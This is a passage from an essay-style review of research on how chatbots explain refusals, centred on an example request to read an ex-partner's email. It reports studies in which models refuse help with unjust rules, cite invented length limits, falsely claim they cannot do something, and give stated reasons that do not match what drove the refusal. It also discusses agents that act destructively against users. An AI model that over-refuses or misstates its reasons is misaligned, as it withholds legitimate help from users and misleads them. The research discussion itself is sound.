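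The survey also shows why some people would benefit from hearing the rule. One in ten respondents didn't know that Twitter had rules. Nearly a third said they had thought the post was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. Some probably gave answers that made them look better, but people can break a rule without knowing about it.

### A mention of terms that nobody reads

Websites most often cite rules in a line saying that by using the site, you agree to its terms. In *The surprising power of a click requirement*, Epstein and Zankich (2022) tested whether such a line makes people more careful. They asked 1,500 people, mostly in the United States, whether they had done 25 illegal, immoral or controversial things, such as driving recklessly or smoking marijuana. They randomly showed each participant no warning, the standard line, or an explicit warning that the site was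 recording their answers and IP address and might share them with companies or government agencies. Some participants also had to click to show that they agreed.

| Warning | Average number of acts admitted | Left before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.80 | 0.7% |
| Standard line | 10.08 | 1.0% |
| Standard line with click | 8.05 | 7.0% |
| Explicit warning | 8.43 | 2.9% |
| Explicit warning with click | 8.20 | 9.5% |

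Without a click, the standard line made no significant difference. Epstein and Zankich conclude that it is equivalent to no warning, but the result is also compatible with a reduction of up to about 1.5 admissions. Only 7.3% of the people who could open the full terms did so, and they kept them open for an average of 23 seconds.

The explicit warning described what would happen to people's answers, while the standard line referred them to a document. "My guidelines don't allow this" has the same weakness as the standard line, because few users will look up the guidelines. A refusal that states the particular rule is more informative.

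The comparison is imperfect because the experiment measured how much people revealed about themselves, not whether they followed a rule. The standard line also became as effective as the explicit warning once people had to click, probably because they noticed it. A refusal appears in place of the answer, so it already has the reader's attention and might do better than a line above a questionnaire. More people left when they had to click, though, and a chatbot user who leaves can take the request elsewhere.

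### Whose decision is it?

A model that refuses by saying "My guidelines don't allow me to" shifts responsibility for the refusal away from itself, like an employee citing company policy, and makes no claim about the user's character. Someone who has asked an innocent question may find that easier to accept than a lecture about privacy.

Citing a rule can also make the refusal look negotiable. The user may infer that the model would otherwise be willing to help, and try to talk it into making an exception. They can also describe the request so that the rule no longer covers it, for example by replying that the ex-partner gave permission. This is easier than answering a harm-based reason, which requires explaining why the ex-partner wouldn't be hurt.

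That is an argument about how people might respond, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Li and colleagues found that policy reasons made up only 6% of refusals, so existing chat logs contain few examples. The policy warning in the PDF editor trial did have some effect, but those users weren't in a conversation and had nobody to argue with. (Whether the policy a model cites really exists is a further problem.)

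### When the rule is indefensible

People sometimes ask a chatbot to help them get around a rule that deserves little respect. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond to such requests. Its examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively.

The study used 1,290 requests, which a language model wrote and the researchers screened. Some requests concerned fair and legitimate rules and served as a control. In the others, the rule had one of four defects: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The researchers kept only cases where a reasonable person would immediately see the problem. Eighteen versions of models from seven families answered the requests, and GPT-5.4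 classified the replies.

Models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules, counting replies that offered sympathy or a legal alternative but not what the user had asked for. They helped with 24.6% of these requests, compared with 4.2% of the control requests, so they distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules. The need for dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals, because models also declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for it.

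In 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. A case counted if the model treated the question as open, even if it didn't conclude that the rule was bad. Human reviewers found such reasoning less often than GPT-5.4 did, so the true figure is probably lower.

Examining the rule seems to have made little difference to whether models helped. This reasoning appeared in 56.5% of the replies that declined and in about 61% of those that helped, a figure derived from the published percentages. Pattison and colleagues argue that models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate, but that this ability doesn't determine whether they refuse.

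Making a model more willing to help isn't enough by itself. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about defective rules, the highest share, but also with a third of those about good ones. Real conversations are also harder than the test cases, because the researchers made sure that each defect was genuine, while a chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. The user in the email example could say that the ex-partner had unfairly locked them out, and the model couldn't check.

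These were mostly other people's rules, such as a landlord's or a government's, rather than the provider's own. Many of the refusals may also have mentioned a separate harm, so the study doesn't isolate refusals that rely on rules alone. Still, it shows a weakness in citing a rule as the reason. Someone who asks how to get around a ban on children in their building already knows about the ban, so telling them it's against the rules adds nothing and puts the model on the landlord's side. If there is a real objection to the method, such as that the family could lose their home for lying on a lease, the model would do better to give that reason and offer help in challenging the ban.

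The study didn't show the replies to users, so their effect on users is unknown. Procedural justice theory suggests that users might accept a refusal more easily after the model has considered their objection. But if models refuse about as readily after considering an objection as without considering one, users may come to see this consideration as a formality.

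## When does an explanation provoke resistance?

An explanation is most likely to provoke resistance when it orders people around or implies that something is wrong with them for asking. In experiments, forceful wording makes readers somewhat angrier and more inclined to argue back, and it probably makes a message slightly less persuasive. But most of these experiments used health advice and asked people how they felt or what they intended to do, so we can't tell from them whether people would circumvent a gentler refusal less often.

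### How reactance works

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel they are losing a freedom, they become motivated to get it back. He called this motivation reactance. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, describes the theory's four parts, which would apply to the email example like this:

1. **Freedom.** The user believes they can do something, such as get a chatbot's help or read the ex-partner's mail. A person who never thought they could do it has no freedom to lose.
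2. **Threat.** Something makes the freedom harder to exercise. Here, the model declines to help or tells the user what they must not do.
3. **Reactance.** The user gets angry and thinks of objections. The reaction is stronger if the freedom matters more to them.
4. **Restoration.** The user tries to get the freedom back.

People can restore a freedom directly by doing what someone has told them not to do. To restore it, the user might get around the refusal by rewording the request or going to another chatbot, or do the harm itself by guessing the password. When a message leads people to do more of what it warns against, researchers call this a boomerang effect.

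People can also restore a freedom indirectly, without repeating the request. The user might want the ex-partner's messages more than before, dismiss the chatbot as useless, deny that reading the messages would hurt anyone, or do something related, such as combing through the ex-partner's public posts.

A refusal with an explanation can threaten two of the user's freedoms. The model withholds its help, and if it adds "You must respect your ex-partner's privacy", it also tells the user how to behave outside the chat. A bare refusal threatens only the first freedom, so an explanation can cause reactance that a bare refusal would not.

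The theory also suggests that wrongly flagged users may resist most. Someone who shares the email account has good reason to think they are free to open it, so they may feel more entitled to object than someone who suspects they have no right to open it.

### Anger and arguing back

For decades, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects instead of measuring it directly. If a message failed or backfired, they could say reactance was the cause, which made the theory hard to test.

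Dillard and Shen changed this in 2005 with two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. They varied how strongly a message threatened the reader's freedom, then compared four accounts of what happens between the threat and the reader's attitude:

- Reactance consists only of counter-arguing, which means thinking of objections to the message.
- It consists only of anger.
- It consists of anger and counter-arguing, each with its own separate effect.
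- It is a single reaction made up of both, and their effects can't be separated.

The last account, which combines anger and objections, fitted the data best on both topics, and the two contributed about equally. Rains and Turner later tested a fifth account, in which anger comes first and produces the objections, but the combined account still did better. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, Rains found that the combined account also fitted the pooled data best. This supports measuring anger and objections together, but it doesn't show that people who score high on both go on to do what the message warned against.

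To measure anger, Dillard and Shen asked people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message had made them, on scales from 0 to 4. To measure counter-arguing, they had people write down their thoughts while reading. Coders separated the thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the remaining negative thoughts. After a refusal in the email example, "It's my account too" would count, but "ugh" would be removed as an expression of feeling.

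Researchers also ask whether readers felt their freedom was threatened, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". This matters because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar. A refused user may be disappointed at not getting an answer, and the frustration ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected can't separate that disappointment from reactance.

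### Which wordings raise or lower reactance

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Forceful messages provoked more anger (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more negative thoughts (0.17) than milder messages did. People who felt more anger or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (−0.23 for anger, −0.18 for negative thoughts).

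These figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses by making people angry:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

If about half of readers accept the advice, a correlation of this size means a forceful message persuades about 5 fewer people in 100 than a mild one. The loss could be smaller, because people who already disagree with a message may be the ones who get angry at it. It could also be larger if forceful wording puts people off in ways that don't involve anger.

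Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants in *Words that trigger* and found that results varied a good deal between studies. Petrova's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026) lists the features that Ma and colleagues coded as threatening: commands such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. Milder messages used words such as "could" and "consider". Messages with more of the threatening features did not provoke a stronger reaction. Many experiments combined several features, so we don't know how much a single "must" contributes.

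The effect of judging the reader is harder to isolate. Reynolds-Tylus gives "stop the denial" as a typical forceful phrase, but it both commands and accuses, so an experiment that uses it can't show how much of the reaction is due to the accusation. This gap matters because most current models often pass judgement when they refuse, as Li and colleagues found.

Offering people a choice seems to lower reactance. In an experiment by Shen, students felt less threatened by advice on preventing skin cancer when it recommended two options, such as sunscreen or protective clothing, instead of one. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues gave people five ways to save energy or water. Those who could choose among them felt less threatened than those told to do all five.

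Researchers have most often tested a closing line that gives the decision back to the reader. Miller, Lane and colleagues (2007), in *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages*, ended some messages with a passage that included "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Others ended with a neutral note about the next step in the study. After advice on exercise, students who read the passage about choice felt less threat to their freedom than those who read the neutral note. Miller and colleagues also found that concrete language got more attention than abstract language and made readers think better of the source. In a refusal, telling the user that an inbox could reveal an ex-partner's new address is more concrete than mentioning "privacy concerns".

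Later results for the closing line are mixed. Bessarabova and colleagues found that it helped after a forceful message about recycling but made no difference after a mild one. Quick and colleagues found no benefit in radio adverts about organ donation, although their line had fewer than 10 words and the one in the 2007 study had more than 50. Bernard's *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process* tested reminders of choice with 396 people. The reminders reduced negative thoughts but not anger, and worked for advice on exercise but not on nutrition. At best, such a line seems to repair some of the damage from forceful wording.

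### Blunt and polite chatbots

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested tone in conversations with a chatbot. Each of their 158 American participants imagined two situations in which they were about to ignore advice they had decided to follow. One situation affected mainly themselves, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The other affected society, such as taking a plane instead of a train. When they told the chatbot their plan, GPT-4o replied in one of three styles:

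- **Direct:** "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke."
- **Polite:** "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal" with some salad.
- **Slips:** "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle", followed by a suggestion.

The slips were meant to sound as if the chatbot had blurted out its real opinion. The table's first four columns show average ratings on seven-point scales. The last two show what participants wrote about their plans, as coded by a researcher who didn't know which style each participant had seen.

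| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Surprise | Plan unaffected | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 1.87 | 27% | 33% |
| Slips | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.52 | 40% | 22% |

The polite style lowered anger by 0.70 standard deviations and the sense of threat by 0.77 compared with the direct style, and it raised persuasiveness by 0.81. A few people described a boomerang effect. One said the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew it was right.

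The differences are large but probably less certain than they look, because each person answered twice and the analysis treated the two answers as if they came from different people. Even in the direct group, most people didn't report much anger. All the participants were acting out plans the researchers had given them.

The researchers also told the model that it didn't need to give reasons in the direct style, but gave no such instruction for the other styles, so some of the benefit of politeness may have come from explanations. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note that participants' comments focused on the style. This gap matters for refusals because a developer would want to know whether a reason helps when the tone stays the same.

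The chatbot with the slips made suggestions instead of giving orders, yet people found it as threatening as the direct one. It also made them feel guiltier than the polite one did. One participant felt "like I was being shamed". The hesitations may have sounded sarcastic, but a disparaging remark may also have cancelled the benefit of polite phrasing. A refusal could have the same problem if it apologises and offers an alternative but still calls the request "deeply inappropriate".

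Participants found the polite style less surprising, and some called it bland or generic. One said they would probably just forget the reply. Cox and colleagues see this as a loss of engagement, but they didn't measure whether people would keep using the chatbot, and all three styles did about equally well at making people stop and think. A refusal doesn't need to entertain anyone, so blandness would do harm only if an undecided user skimmed past the reason. It may even help with a curious user, because a dull refusal offers less of a challenge.

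### Do people turn against a chatbot that disagrees?

When a model explains a refusal by pointing to harm, it disagrees with the user about whether the act is acceptable. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. A user who wants to read an ex-partner's mail may therefore give less weight to the model's claims about harm once it has disagreed with them.

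*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart (2026) on a subject close to the email example. In the study, 438 people discussed a romantic or relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

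The longer replies could mean that people were thinking harder, as Hall and Hart interpret them, or that they were arguing back, which is half of how researchers measure reactance. Without knowing what the replies contained, we can't tell whether people were reconsidering their position or defending it.

Contradicting people doesn't always make them hold their view more firmly. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people using an AI to help diagnose medical symptoms. When the AI agreed with them, their confidence rose by 0.96 points. When it disagreed, their confidence barely changed (−0.09), yet many switched to the AI's diagnosis. A boomerang effect would have made them more confident in their own answer. However, these people wanted a correct diagnosis and the AI offered them one, while a model that refuses is withholding what the user wants.

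How a chatbot disagrees may matter as much as whether it disagrees. Hruschka and Appel (2026) argue that people respond to how a chatbot converses as well as to what it says, much as they do with other people. *Designed to Agree*, a newsletter article, describes experiments in which some conversations with a chatbot left people more intellectually humble and more willing to engage with humans who disagreed with them. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

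A developer who tries to avoid resistance by having the model take the user's side as far as possible risks making the user more certain they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. After one interaction with an AI that flattered and affirmed them, people were more convinced that they were right in a conflict with someone else and less willing to repair it. They also trusted and preferred that AI. A refusal that begins by telling an angry user that their suspicions are completely justified might calm them and still make them more determined to read the messages.

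### What the theory predicts for the email request

Each kind of reason can trigger or avoid reactance, depending on how the model words it. The table gives examples. The examples are predictions from the theory, and nobody has tested them on users whose requests were refused.

| Reason | Should provoke more resistance | Should provoke less resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "You must stop and think about what you are doing to your ex-partner." | "An inbox can show where someone lives now, which can put them in danger, so I won't help with this." |
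| Rule | "You are strictly forbidden to ask for this." | "I don't help with getting into other people's accounts. If you share this one, I can help you recover your access." |
| Law | "You must not do this. You will be prosecuted." | "I won't help with this. In many countries, opening someone's email without permission is a crime." |

A harm-based reason should provoke little resistance if it describes the ex-partner's situation and lets the user draw the conclusion. In two studies, Shen found that the more empathy people felt during anti-smoking and drink-driving adverts, the less reactance they showed. Gardner and Leshner found that diabetes advice felt less threatening when it mentioned the effect on family and friends instead of on the patient.

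In the chatbot experiment, the direct style was less persuasive when the issue affected society (2.39) than when it affected the user (2.84), but the other two styles did about equally well in both situations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, since people may mind being given orders about harm to others more than they mind hearing about it.

A rule-based reason doesn't accuse the user of anything, but it can look negotiable, so it might lead to less anger and more circumvention than a harm-based one. A user might resist a harm-based reason differently, such as by deciding that the ex-partner has nothing to fear.

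Whether a legal reason provokes resistance depends largely on what the user already believes. Someone who accepts that they have no right to open another person's mail doesn't lose a freedom when the model mentions the law, but someone who thinks an ex-partner's affairs are still their business may take a threat of prosecution as a challenge. The co-owner of the account should react most strongly to the model's warning about committing a crime.

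A bare refusal gives the user no argument to dispute and doesn't comment on how they should live. It can still seem curt, and several people in the direct group of the chatbot experiment felt ignored. Some users may prefer a notice that says little. *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* (Davy, Beaufoy and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 people who considered themselves at risk of viewing child sexual abuse material. They discussed an app that people could install to block it, and the findings favoured quiet, subtle notices. But users of the app would have chosen to be blocked, and they worried about others discovering it, so they may have wanted discretion more than freedom from pressure.

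### Would less anger mean less circumvention?

An explanation that makes people angry might not make them resist. Anger often doesn't predict behaviour, and researchers usually measure only the anger. In Bernard's experiment, forceful messages made people angrier and prompted more negative thoughts than mild messages did, but they also led to more positive attitudes. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated humanlike AI more highly but were more likely to comply with AI that sounded robotic. A developer who chose the wording of refusals by user ratings could pick wording that people like but don't act on.

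Cox and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and colleagues that comes closer to circumvention. It looked at how people turn down a friend's request. Wordings with "could" or "should" seemed more polite, but they didn't necessarily make the friend less likely to ask again. Politeness may do even less to stop repeated requests to a chatbot, because users risk very little by asking again when no friendship is at stake.

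Most of the wording experiments also leave people free to do what they like. Someone who reads a leaflet about exercise can ignore it, so "You are free to decide for yourself" is true. A refused user has already lost the model's help. In the email example, the line would either be false or sound like permission to break into the account by other means. A model can mention only real choices, such as getting help to recover a shared account or to find a lawful way to get documents from an ex-partner. The experiments in which people could choose between recommended options give some reason to expect this to help, but those options all served the same goal, whereas help with securing your own account doesn't let you read someone else's.

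Users' expectations may also matter more than wording. Cox and colleagues cite research in which people resisted commands less when they had expected an assertive machine. If everyone knew that chatbots never help with breaking into accounts, few users would feel that a refusal had taken anything away, but inconsistent refusals lead users to expect that they might get help.

The health studies also differ from refusals that protect someone else, because Ma and colleagues included only messages about the reader's own health and left out topics such as organ donation. People may resent any interference in what they eat or drink because they have a strong claim to decide it themselves. Many know they have a much weaker claim to decide who reads an ex-partner's email, so forceful wording could provoke less resistance when the model is protecting someone else.

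Finally, a message can annoy people and still work. One participant in the chatbot experiment would probably have gone out to vote after the direct message, but only because it was a reminder, not because the chatbot had "ordered me to". Some visitors who turned back from the decoy pornography site may also have resented the police warning, but Prichard and colleagues did not ask how it made them feel.

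## Can a model's stated reason be accurate?

A model's reason is most likely to be accurate when it is about the world, for example that an inbox can show where someone lives. The model is more likely to be wrong when it tells users how the law applies to them, what will happen to them, or why it refused. Such mistakes can undo the benefit of giving a reason. Someone who shares an email account with an ex-partner and reads that opening it is a crime will probably think the model is wrong, and may not believe its next warning.

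### Three tests of a reason

A stated reason can be true in general, it can apply to the request, and it can be what caused the refusal. Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose a model declines to copy out an old novel, and its stated reason is that copyright law restricts copying. The law does restrict copying, but the reason doesn't apply if the novel's copyright has expired, and the model may have declined because of a violent scene instead.

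The table applies the tests to the refusals of the email request.

| Reason | True in general? | Applies to this request? | Caused the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: it would expose the ex-partner's messages and could put them in danger | Yes | Only if the account isn't also the user's | Possibly, but the model can't confirm it |
| Rule: the guidelines don't allow it | Only if the provider has such a rule | Not if the user shares the account | Possibly, through training, even if the model never looked up the rule |
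| Law: it is a crime in many countries, and the user could face prosecution | Yes | Depends on the country, permission and ownership | Doubtful if the model would also refuse where the act is legal |

The harm-based refusal is the most likely to be accurate, partly because it is conditional. Its statement that the ex-partner could be in danger "if they are trying to keep their distance" stays true even if the model has misjudged the couple.

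### What a model doesn't know about the law

Whether it is a crime to open an account in someone else's name depends on facts that a model usually doesn't have:

- **Country.** The user may not say where they live, and the ex-partner may live under different laws.
- **Consent.** The ex-partner may have given permission, or may have given it once and since withdrawn it.
- **Authorisation.** An executor settling a dead person's affairs may have a legal right to open the account.
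- **Age.** A parent may be allowed to check a young child's email, and a user who is a minor may face different consequences from an adult.

A model can ask about these things but can't check the answers.

Models also make legal mistakes when given all the relevant text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Refusals were rare, at 1.2% to 3.9%, but some of the reasons were dubious. The GPT models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences let anyone reproduce its text with attribution. GPT-5 declined to reproduce a page about the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against well-known men, because the allegations "could be defamatory".

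Much of any legal risk from repeating that page may fall on the provider rather than the user. A refusal that mentions the law but doesn't specify who bears the risk can make a user think they have done something illegal. The law may also be another country's. DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer must follow rules on political content, refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a similar concern about models that are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

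Legal errors do the most damage to people who take the law seriously. A woman whose ex-partner has changed her email password might ask how to get back into her account. If she reads that she could be prosecuted, she may give up, while a determined intruder would ignore the same warning. Some people who called the support service after seeing Pornhub's warning did fear going to jail.

A model can reduce the risk by stating the condition: "If you don't have permission, opening this account is a crime in many countries." The woman can then see that the warning doesn't apply to her. But the condition also makes the warning less forceful, and people seem to pay less attention to vague warnings than to specific ones.

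### What providers do about users who break the rules

"You could face prosecution" is also a prediction. Deterrence depends on whether people believe such predictions, and the model can't make them come true, so the provider's actions matter.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, describes how the company handles possible violence:

1. Automated systems scan conversations and behaviour for signs that a user is breaking the rules.
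2. Trained staff read what the systems flag, together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.
3. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account and the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases further. They notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

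OpenAI can contact the police even if a user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because people may be dangerous without spelling out a plan.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 after its systems detected possible misuse, but did not refer her to the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that she had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

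OpenAI has since announced further steps. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that the company had decided to tell parents with linked accounts when their child breaks its rules on violence. In October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so it isn't clear how much its practice has changed. It also gave no breakdown of the cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Regular reports are due to start in early 2027.

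Separately from referrals, governments can request user data. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) discloses data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

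Less is public about Anthropic's process. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, draws on news coverage of two cases in 2026. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police. About six weeks later, it reported a Florida woman who had written that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her. The man said he had been joking, and the woman said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa doesn't object to either report, but complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

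These policies make only some warnings credible. In the email example, a model could truthfully say that the user might lose their account, since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access. But the provider is unlikely to call the police about a request to read an ex-partner's email unless the conversation also suggests violence. If the user is prosecuted, it will probably be because the ex-partner noticed the intrusion and complained.

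A warning is easier to believe when the company issuing it also controls the consequence. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced messages for people who seek child sexual abuse material. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) says the consequences can range from a warning to a temporary suspension and, for repeated violations, permanent removal. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says the messages also point people towards help. In the decoy-site trials, pointing people towards help worked about as well as a threat.

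### Why the model shouldn't decide

The company contacted the police about the woman in Florida after a monitoring system separate from Claude flagged her messages and staff read them. Claude did not report her. A model that writes "I will report you" may therefore have no means of doing so.

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, can act against the user. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) argues that they shouldn't. It says an agent that disapproves of a task should stop and say so, and the provider should decide whether to ban the account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities.

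Part of the argument is that if developers teach a model that it may sabotage people when it thinks this is justified, the habit may spread to situations they didn't intend. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. Someone could make an innocent user look guilty, and because developers train models to hold firm when users push back, the user might not be able to talk the model out of it. hadad adds that serious offenders can isolate their AI systems so that these can't take such action, which leaves most of the harm to fall on legitimate users.

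The same reasoning applies to reporting people to the police. OpenAI's reviewers can look at a pattern across several conversations, and users can appeal a ban. A model often has only one conversation as evidence and may not be able to tell a threat from a joke.

Human review takes time, though. The user made the August threat on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. In an emergency, that could be too late. A faster system could still leave the decision to the provider's staff, with the model alerting them at once.

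### What an empty threat costs

Users learn from what happens after a warning. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a probability *q* that the provider acts on its warnings. If it does, each warned request has a chance *c* of leading to a consequence the user would notice. After *n* warnings and no consequence, the user should believe that the warnings are real with probability

*q* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ / [*q* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*]

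If *q* is 50% and *c* is 20%, for example, the user's belief falls to about 25% after five warnings without consequences and 10% after ten. If the user expects consequences to be rare, with *c* at 1%, ten such warnings barely change the belief. But the warning had little effect on this user to begin with, because they never thought any single request was likely to get them into trouble.

False warnings can make people doubt true ones. Someone who has read "You will be reported" after asking about lock-picking may assume that a real notice about closing their account is also false. This matters most for undecided users, whom a believable warning might have stopped.

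Real enforcement does little to restore belief in warnings if nobody hears about it. OpenAI says most of its enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so other users don't see it. Regular reports on bans and referrals could make true warnings more credible, but they might also discourage people from talking to a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it could have directed to help.

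### Invented rules and false inability

A rule-based reason is easier to check than a prediction if the provider has published the rule. In the audit by Dai and colleagues, the most common dubious reason was a length limit that didn't appear in OpenAI's documentation. Excessive length was a stated reason in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. One of these GPT-4.1 refusals was for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. The page was longer than almost all the others, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

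The researchers then retried the refused texts after cutting them to about 19,000 characters. GPT-4.1 repeated some of them but still refused others as too long. Length may therefore have contributed to some refusals, but cutting a page can also remove a sensitive passage, and the same request can get a different answer by chance. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 runs, although it hadn't refused that page before.

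"I can't help with that" is a milder case. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI guidance that asked models to keep most refusals to a short apology and "a brief statement of inability". People often say "I can't" when they mean "I won't", and few users would take it as a technical claim. Li and colleagues count such stock phrases as bare refusals, not claims of inability.

The phrase becomes misleading when the model adds a false explanation, such as that it has no access to the information. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), a case study of one model, describes such refusals on subjects related to the provider and its policies. On other subjects, the same model readily compared, analysed and speculated without any special access, and it occasionally admitted the inconsistency. "I won't help with this" would have been true and just as short.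 A user who discovers such a falsehood has reason to doubt the model's other explanations.

### Do models know why they refuse?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour. Even a true reason that applies to the request can be unfaithful.

In the audit, GPT-5 began refusing two Wikipedia pages about abortion in early September 2025, though it had not refused them before. Its explanations mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages". But the researchers always used the same version of each page, so those details had been there all along. If the change wasn't due to chance, something other than the text must have caused it. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that week, but they could only speculate about a connection, and OpenAI announced no change of policy.

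Models are fairly good at predicting whether they will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict this for 300 requests and reworded versions of them, then gave the models the same requests in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model refused the request.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
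|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

The models were much worse at predicting their own refusals on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where a wrongly flagged user would most need a reliable explanation. Their stated confidence often didn't reflect their uncertainty, and GPT-5.2 gave 80% of its wrong predictions with the highest confidence. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that a model can identify the cause of its refusal, just as a person can be sure they will turn down an invitation without knowing why.

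Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons more directly, though with small open models and not with refusals. The models chose between possible answers to a question, each with a short profile, and named something missing from the profile of an answer they had ruled out. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

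In the main comparison of 387 such cases, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The stated reasons therefore seem to have had some influence, but the result didn't clearly replicate with three other models or with more answers to choose from. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact cited as missing.

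Research on models' internals also gives grounds for caution about their stated reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety largely share one internal signal. It describes refusal as "a shared commitment subsequently specified" in different ways. This is consistent with a model's refusal being determined before the reason for it, but it doesn't prove that any particular stated reason is false.

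Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may be able to give more accurate reasons for refusing. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that this written reasoning affects whether a model refuses. An explanation that matches the reasoning is therefore more likely to describe the cause of the refusal, but the reply the user sees may not match the reasoning.

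Developers could also train models to explain themselves, though this is difficult for refusals. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tried to teach a model to say which instructions would lead it to refuse. Changing the instructions rarely turned an answer into a refusal, so the training data contained very few examples of this, and the model never learned to predict it.

### When a filter made the decision

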